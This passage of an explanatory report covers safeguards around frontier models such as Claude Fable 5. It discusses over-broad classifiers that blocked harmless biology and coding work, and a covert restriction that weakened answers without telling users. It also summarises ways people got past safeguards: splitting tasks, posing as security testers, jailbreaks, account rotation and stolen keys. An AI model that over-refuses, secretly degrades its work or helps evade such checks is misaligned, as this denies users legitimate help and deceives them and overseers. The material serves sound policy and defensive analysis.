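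The effect was largest on tasks that involved building working attacks. In one test, models received crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and had to turn them into exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. A Fable user who asks for the same work should get roughly the Opus result, although Fable has the same weights as Mythos.

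That last step is partly an inference. The system card gives hacking scores for Mythos 5 with safeguards off but none for Fable 5, because the classifiers fired consistently across the tests and Fable would in effect perform like Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic also published results for Fable set to block flagged requests rather than fall back, and it made no progress on the hacking tasks. However, nobody in that evaluation tried to evade the safeguards, so the result shows only that the classifiers detect open attempts.

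Classifiers may not recognise a long task as an attack until several steps in, when some of the work is already under way. ExploitBench is a test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on this test, after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300.

Fallback removes less capability where the weaker model is nearly as good. Mythos 5 reproduced known flaws from a description 83.8% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 78.1% of the time. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 therefore makes little difference unless Opus's own safeguards stop it. Anthropic claims only that Fable gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, which is the most this kind of fallback can achieve.

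Outside the covered topics, the two models behave almost identically. Anthropic tested them with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no system prompt. Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. This would be expected if both models rely on the same trained refusals and the added classifiers seldom fire on these requests.

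Anthropic also planned a programme for biomedical researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A vaccine laboratory and a team defending a power grid could then use the same weights with different classifiers switched off. In the launch announcement, Anthropic calls the laboratory's version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another. The names indicate which safeguards are active, not whether the weights differ.

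### Attempts to defeat Fable's safeguards

Anthropic said at the launch that an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, however, most of that effort went into a public competition with about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable's. Two attempts succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks and with a method tailored to that task. A private competition against Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

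The contest rules made attacks harder than they might be elsewhere. Participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back after a block, and it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. The older models could usually do these simple tasks, so the low figure for Fable 5 reflects refusals and blocks rather than lack of ability.

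Specialists made more progress. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier method and got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite Fable's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the final version of Fable's hacking safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one.

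The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using the time its testers had needed to compare Fable's robustness with that of other models, because the testers were also adapting their methods to long tasks. Even so, the result is a better guide to what a skilled attacker can do than the bounty's count of hours, since participants with fewer tools accounted for much of that time.

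Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Such classifiers need regular updates. The classifier that Poireault described on 1 July, for example, was a response to the jailbreak that led to the models' suspension in June.

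### Over-blocking and the developer's response

Anthropic deliberately made Fable's classifiers broad. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer confident that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. The virus is useful for delivering gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many that were plainly harmless.

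A topic filter of this kind makes a different trade-off from a classifier that looks for harmful intent. If the filter's rule covers biology, it correctly flags a schoolchild's question about cells, even though nobody wants that question blocked. The rate also varies widely between users, although it averages under 5% of sessions. Digital Applied (2026), an outside analysis of the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of programming and command-line work, triggered a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

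Users complained almost immediately. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Some users reported that sessions on harmless subjects stopped mid-task. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time.

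Researchers objected more strongly to the safeguard on AI development, because it was hidden. At first, Fable gave deliberately weaker help with work such as designing the systems that train large models, without notifying users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a visible fallback instead. The article still objects to the rule itself, arguing that a supplier should not stop customers from building products that might compete with its own.

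The dispute shows why telling users when a safeguard changes the response matters. A user who sees a fallback message can rephrase the question, use another model or report the mistake. If the answer is weakened without notice, the user may take it for the model's best work, and the developer will get fewer reports of false alarms.

In early August, Anthropic announced looser biology safeguards after spending several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. After the change, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology usually reached Fable, while dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The reduction alone does not show whether dangerous requests also reached Fable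 more often.

Dangerous biology is hard to separate from legitimate biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic says malicious users exploit this by presenting dangerous requests as ordinary research. A looser rule helps more legitimate researchers, but it also lets through more of these disguised requests.

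The next versions kept the division between the two models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, Fable's additional safeguards prevent it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Version 5.2 followed in November, and Mythos again lacks those safeguards, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Anthropic takes applications for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

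## What do rate limits, stored records and account bans add?

A classifier usually judges one exchange or one conversation at a time, but some misuse is visible only when someone compares many of them. Hosts therefore also limit how fast customers can send requests, keep records to search later, and ban customers who break the rules. These measures are all part of the serving stack.

### Misuse spread over many requests

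A user can split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a person who used Claude to buy restricted goods for Russian government and defence customers. The work consisted of price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* mentions Russian-speaking operators who asked ChatGPT for help with malware code one step at a time after it refused their direct requests.

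In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that splitting a task into separate requests often worked on models that refused the task when asked directly, and that filters had trouble detecting the parts. They argue for "stateful" defences, which judge a user's requests together.

Another problem is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a person or program sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A single blocked variation is not unusual, so only the number of blocked variations reveals the attempt.

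An actor can also use many accounts, so that none builds up a suspicious history. In a campaign known as ScopeCreep, Russian-speaking malware developers used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions and made small improvements to their code in each, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*.

An actor can also use someone else's account. A thief who finds an API key in a company's published code can send requests in that company's name. Anthropic describes one stolen key that criminals used for about three weeks, and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

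### How a ban changes the odds

Suppose a person keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each version has a probability $p$ of getting past the filter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If the host bans the person after 20 attempts, the probability falls to $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%. To achieve the same reduction without a ban, the developer would need a filter that let through only one attempt in 50,000 instead of one in 1,000.

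The 2% figure holds only if the host notices every failure. If it notices one in ten and bans the person after the twentieth it notices, the person gets about 200 attempts and an 18% chance of success. The figure also depends on banned people being unable to return. Someone with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts again, and the chance goes back to 63%. Later attempts may also be better, since people learn from each block.

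However, the calculation treats one success as enough. A long hacking operation needs many useful answers, so a ban partway through can still prevent much of the harm.

Waiting for 20 failures also gives ordinary customers some protection. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 of them should get about one false alarm and would almost never reach 20 by chance. But some customers get many more false alarms than others. A virologist might set off the filter several times a day, and a system that only counts flags can't distinguish that from a persistent attack.

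### What the host needs to know

These measures all depend on information about the customer, and some need much more of it than others.

| Measure | What the host needs to know |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Which account sent each request |
| Stored records | The text of requests and answers |
| Links between accounts | Email addresses, payment details, network addresses and patterns of use |
| Human review | The content of flagged conversations, with enough context to judge them |
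| Suspension or ban | Which accounts to close and, ideally, who controls them |
| Identity check | Who the customer is, with documents to prove it |
| Verified access | The customer's identity, work, intended use and security arrangements |

A rate limit makes the attempts take longer but doesn't change the 63% in the example. At 60 requests a minute, 1,000 attempts take less than 17 minutes. At 100 a day they take ten days, which gives the host time to notice. But businesses need high limits, and an actor with enough accounts can stay below them. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 860 a day, or about one every 100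 seconds. A limit low enough to stop this would probably also have cut off many legitimate software products.

Stored records let the host search for patterns after the fact. Anthropic requires records for Fable and Mythos to be stored for 30 days, and in some clouds the reseller holds them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule mainly affects organisations that previously had zero data retention, some of which have exemptions. An actor could still outlast this period by working slowly enough, because the only conversations that remain after 30 days are those that automated systems have flagged or that the law requires Anthropic to keep.

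Investigators connect accounts by looking for shared infrastructure and behaviour. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from China. The accounts within each group produced social media posts on the same themes, and OpenAI banned them together. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one by one. Even this may not be enough, since after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

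The opposite mistake is to treat one account as one person. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Judging all those messages together could make innocent customers look guilty. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that detecting a task split between accounts depends on reliable links between identities, and notes that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

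Anthropic asks some customers to prove their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who fail. But a check on a company may not identify the people using its account. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the identity checks OpenAI introduced for API customers in 2025 verified organisations but not individual users. Criminals can also defeat identity checks. One group in Anthropic's report used automation to get through them when opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and tricked other people into completing genuine checks for it.

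### Verified access for security professionals

Classifiers that block hacking requests also hinder defenders, so Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards for vetted professionals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

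Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work, and attest that they have the required security controls. By default, they must accept data retention and human review of flagged activity. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. Using the model on a client's systems needs separate permission. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on.

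The security controls address stolen credentials. A thief who took a verified customer's API key would also get that customer's relaxed safeguards. Defense Access customers therefore have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys and adopt a login method that resists phishing. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and the company later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak Access and offers two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI asks organisations for a contact person, their intended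 use and legal attestations.

The Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has the Red tier. In both tiers, OpenAI's systems may still block a request or send it to a fallback model, and the model itself may refuse.

### Cases from the developers' threat reports

Both companies publish reports on misuse they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its team usually investigates suspicious activity, tries to work out who is responsible and bans the accounts. The team then uses the findings to improve Anthropic's safeguards and may share the findings with governments and other companies.

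In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Its software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. The group avoided notice for long enough to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say how long the operation had been running by then. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organisations where appropriate. The software could send several requests a second, so an account could do a lot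 before investigators found and banned it.

Another case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. A military institute was to carry out the work, which involved altering how well the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content.

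Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. When Claude would refuse a biology question, the operator sent it to a more permissive model instead. The classifier had blocked the original request, but the bans did not keep the operator out, so the 2% in the earlier calculation would be far too optimistic for an actor like this.

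Sometimes a provider first learns of misuse from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages to victims and create fake dating profiles and forged documents. Their communications suggest they may have contacted hundreds of people. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. The report does not specify how long the scammers had been using ChatGPT.

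These reports cover only the misuse that developers noticed and chose to publish, so they can't show how much goes undetected. They also represent a tiny share of enforcement. Anthropic bans millions of accounts a year, but when it studied accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques in 832 cases.

### Objections and replies

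Privacy is the most obvious objection to required storage. Companies choose zero data retention because they handle medical records, legal advice or trade secrets, and a storage requirement forces many of them to choose between confidentiality and the most capable models. Anthropic replies that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These limits reduce the risk but can't remove it, since any stored conversation can leak. The chikungunya case is still a strong argument for storage, because the platform used zero data retention specifically to avoid detection.

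Bans can also come too late. In one breach in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and keeping records for 30 days would not have prevented the theft. Enforcement works better against slower operations. Anthropic stopped several propaganda networks before they had built an audience, because their operators were using Claude to plan campaigns and write the material. When a single answer could cause harm, a host has to rely on safeguards that act before the answer is delivered.

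Wrongful bans are harder to measure. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that people appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because many banned accounts were probably fakes whose owners had no reason to appeal, while some legitimate customers may have given up. No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users, notes that only about 3.3% of appeals succeeded in the previous six months. It wants every appeal to receive a real review, a reason and a path to reinstatement. Anthropic offers an appeal form and lets people with banned consumer accounts export their data.

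Verification programmes can also exclude people who work alone or for small firms. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help analyse a malicious software package that targeted Claude Code. The tool refused and directed the writer to the verification programme. A large company can assign someone to handle the application and the security requirements, but an independent researcher has to do both alone and still can't get Anthropic's higher tiers.

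Anthropic points out that reviewing code, fixing known flaws and sorting security alerts need no verification. OpenAI says it will keep expanding access as its safeguards improve. But approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed some users from Daybreak Blue, apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

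## Which safeguards are hard to assign to either side?

Account bans belong to the serving stack because they work the same way whatever model they protect, and trained refusals belong to the weights because they work on any machine that runs them. Other safeguards are harder to assign because they depend on both the weights and the serving stack, or have weights of their own. It helps to ask whether a safeguard still works after someone copies only the main model's weights to a clean machine, and who can change it and how quickly.

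### System prompts

A system prompt improved Claude Fable 5's responses in one of Anthropic's tests, in which another Claude model played a user in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable responded appropriately throughout 58% of the conversations without a system prompt and 96% with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai. The margins of error were 14 and 6 percentage points, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

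The system prompt corrected some of Fable's faults better than others. Anthropic had added instructions to stop Fable from, for example, suggesting that users were depressed when they hadn't mentioned a diagnosis, and it did this less often. The prompt did less to stop Fable from sometimes agreeing that self-harm was an effective way of coping, so Anthropic is considering a fix in the training of future models. Fable also refused more harmless requests on claude.ai (0.49%) than it did without a system prompt (0.01%).

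Results also vary between models. In long conversations about child safety, Fable's score rose from 88% without a prompt to 96% on claude.ai, while the score for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 92% to 85%. The two models may not have had identical prompts, but an operator can't assume that a prompt will help every model.

A prompt can also correct a fact that has gone out of date since training. The US National Eating Disorders Association has discontinued its helpline, but Fable may still recommend it. On claude.ai, the system prompt directs the model to another organisation's helpline. An operator that uses the API without a similar instruction may send people to the discontinued one.

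Someone who copied Fable's weights to a clean machine would get the trained tendency to follow system prompts but not the system prompt itself, so they could write their own. Anthropic controls the prompt on claude.ai and can change it almost immediately. When a pharmacy chain uses the API, the chain controls the prompt, even though the model still runs on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic encourages API customers to add instructions comparable to those in the claude.ai prompt.

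A system prompt is a serving-stack safeguard that relies on the model's trained ability to follow instructions. Changing the prompt alone can fix a fault only if the model follows the new instruction.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

A probe, such as the one that screens Fable's traffic, uses activations, the long lists of numbers that the main model computes as it processes each token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the simplest version, a linear probe, which computes a score at each token:

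$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and $w$ is the list of the probe's own weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant, $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has only three activations per token, and a harmful request produces the values 2, −1 and 0.5. If the probe's weights are 1.5, −1 and 0, and $b$ is −2, the total is 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2, which gives a score of 0.88. A second model might represent the same request as −1, 0.5 and 2. The same probe would compute −1.5 − 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −4, which gives a score of 0.02. The second model may have processed the request just as well, but the probe's weights don't match the way that model stores the information.

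Developers train a probe on labelled examples and leave the main model unchanged. The main difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score those openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise a single extreme score could cause an entire answer to be flagged.

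A probe adds very little computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate language model for a second check. The final score weighted the probe at 55% and that model at 45%. In earlier tests, combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

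*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes for Google DeepMind on requests for help with hacking. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and examined only user inputs, not the model's answers. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole input, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. For example, 50 suspicious tokens among 50,000 ordinary ones make up only about 0.1% of the average. One of the team's new designs relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead, and it worked better on long inputs.

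The best probes matched Gemini classifiers that cost over 10,000 times as much to run. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products. They acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

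The probe is a separate file from the main model's weights, and a copy of those weights includes neither the probe nor the software that supplies it with activations. In this respect, a probe belongs to the serving stack. But unlike an ordinary text classifier, it can't move freely from one model to another. When Anthropic put safeguards like Fable's on Claude Opus 4.8 for a public jailbreak contest, it reused the text classifier but used the same data to train a new probe on Opus's activations. Anthropic cautions that the two systems were not identical because the probes differed.

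Only someone with access to the model's activations can train or run a probe. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. An operator that receives only text through an API doesn't have access, so it depends on the host to run and update the probe. If the developer retrains the model, it may also have to refit the probe.

### Guard models with weights of their own

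Some developers publish classifiers for other people to run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two, which OpenAI made by further training its open-weight gpt-oss models. Anyone may download, modify and use them. Meta also offers its Llama Guard models, which check requests and answers, for download.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and the text to check against it, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs gpt-oss on its own machines and wants to catch any answer that recommends a dose for a baby. It can write that rule into the policy and add another the next day without retraining. A conventional classifier would usually need new examples and more training.

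This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computation on this kind of safety reasoning. To limit the computation, it uses smaller classifiers to select the content that needs a closer check, and it runs some checks in the background so that users don't have to wait. A company that hosts its own model would have to build similar arrangements or pay for a guard model to check everything, so it has a reason to leave the guard out.

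Someone who copies only gpt-oss doesn't get the separate guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. If they copy both, they get the guard's trained ability to judge text, but they still need to write a policy and build software that acts on its judgments. OpenAI leaves users to decide "how, if at all" to use those judgments, and it can't update or withdraw the copies of either model that people already have.

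A guard model is part of the serving stack, even though it consists of weights. Its behaviour depends partly on training and partly on a policy that the host can quickly rewrite. When a host claims that its safeguards are "in the weights", the claim is ambiguous unless the host specifies whether it means the weights of the guard model or those of the model it guards.

### Weakening answers without notice

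The most disputed case was Fable 5's original restriction on helping to develop leading AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the passage describing it, which Anthropic later removed from the system card. The safeguard would make Fable's answers less effective without telling users, through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

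In prompt modification, software changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to give only general advice. With a steering vector, software changes the model's activations instead. It adds a fixed list of numbers $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, so that $h_t$ becomes $h_t + \alpha v$. This pushes the model towards or away from a certain kind of answer. Like a probe, a steering vector has to match the particular model.

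Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights, often an add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. A host can load the add-on for some requests and not for others. This method comes closest to a trained-in safeguard, because training produces the weaker answer. But if the add-on is stored in its own file, someone who copies only the main weights won't get the add-on.

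All three methods can therefore operate from the serving stack, and the developer can withdraw them without retraining the main model. But they are hard to locate from outside. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to design software for training a large model and gets a poor answer. The model may lack the skill, or the host may have weakened the answer. Repeating the test through the same service would not show which, because any safeguard would probably apply again. Testing the weights without the added safeguard would, but Anthropic's customers don't have that access.

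Anthropic imposed the restriction because it thought Fable might help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. These reasons support the restriction, but they don't necessarily justify hiding it.

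Critics objected to both. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying others the same help, and so gain power over them. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said that concentrating such capabilities would slow scientific progress.

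Zvi Mowshowitz called the hidden intervention a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, to keep others from using Fable to build frontier models. The distinction is useful because a developer can restrict a kind of work and still disclose each intervention.

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, but warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. The restriction remained, but flagged requests now led to the same visible fallback or block as requests on Fable's other restricted topics.

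The revised system card adds that early prototypes of the original method caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase such distress, but the prototypes' problems suggest that weakening a model's answers while it runs can have unintended effects.

### Sealed systems on a customer's premises

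A company may want to run a model in its own building without receiving a usable copy of the weights. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two ways to do this with Gemini. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software.

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the connected version requires hardware of a type Google has certified and runs Gemini in confidential virtual machines. These machines generally encrypt their memory, so the computer's owner can't simply read the weights from it. A second protection, remote attestation, checks which software is running. The processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software, and a separate service compares it with the approved version. If a safety filter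 were part of the approved software, removing it would change the fingerprint and the check would fail. Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection for remote attestation.

The air-gapped version can't depend on such a connection. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, as of April 2026, require the customer to keep the machines in secured rooms, log access to the models, limit that access to staff with a legitimate need, and report any breach promptly. These rules protect the weights partly through the customer's conduct, even though the customer has no licence to the weights and may not download any part of them.

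Under the same terms, updating Gemini's filters appears to be Google's job, although no clause mentions filter updates specifically. Gemini is available only as part of a system that Google operates, and customers can use it only through Google's API. Customers who operate other Google software on the platform themselves must install new releases within 30 days, but this duty does not extend to Gemini. A customer may change or disable a filter only if the service permits it, and is then solely responsible for the resulting output.

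Google can replace a faulty filter remotely on its own cloud servers, but at a site with no outside connection, someone has to bring the new software in. The filter at such a site may stay out of date for longer, even if Google controls it and nobody there has permission to alter it.

If someone copied only Gemini's weights from the site to a clean machine, any separate filters would stay behind, just as they would if the weights were copied from Google's cloud. The sealed system makes the weights harder to copy, but it doesn't make the filters part of them.

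Running a model on the customer's premises does not by itself give the customer control of the safeguards. With the air-gapped version of Gemini, the weights and serving software are in the customer's building, but Google operates the service and decides which filter settings the customer may change.

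## Who controls the safeguards under API access and cloud resale?

A developer that sells access directly to an operator both trains the model and runs the serving stack. Under cloud resale, the developer shares control with a host. Their agreement affects who stores the records, who reviews flagged requests and who can close an account.

### The developer's own API

Suppose the pharmacy chain buys access to Claude directly from Anthropic. Anthropic trains the weights, sets the classifiers' thresholds and can suspend the chain's account. The chain controls what it adds, such as the system prompt, any moderation calls and the rules for who may use its website. It can't turn off the classifiers unless Anthropic approves it for relaxed safeguards.

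When Anthropic tightened Fable's cybersecurity classifier in July 2026 and loosened the biology classifier in August, API customers had nothing to install and could not keep the old versions. The July classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so a programmer could get more false alarms without changing anything.

A developer can enforce its rules even when it stores no conversations. Under zero data retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can tell that an account has triggered the classifiers repeatedly, although it can't go back and read the requests.

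The developer can also stop serving a model altogether. Anthropic did this in June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US government order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report soon after the 9 June launch.

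Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter did not specify the national security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

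The order did not apply to US citizens, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Anthropic also asked Amazon Web Services (AWS) to revoke access for all users there.

Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In its later tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic argued that leading developers could launch almost nothing if governments recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe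 launches, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little new help, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have gotten Fable to produce. That uncertainty is a reason to suspend a model first and investigate afterwards, especially since a host can reverse a suspension.

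The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the company's security chief, Amy Herzog, said that Fable would be back on Amazon's cloud that day too. But Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) describes a check of one of Amazon's access points on 1 July that did not find the model in any region tried, though it was available through that access point by 5 July.

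### What changed when the models returned

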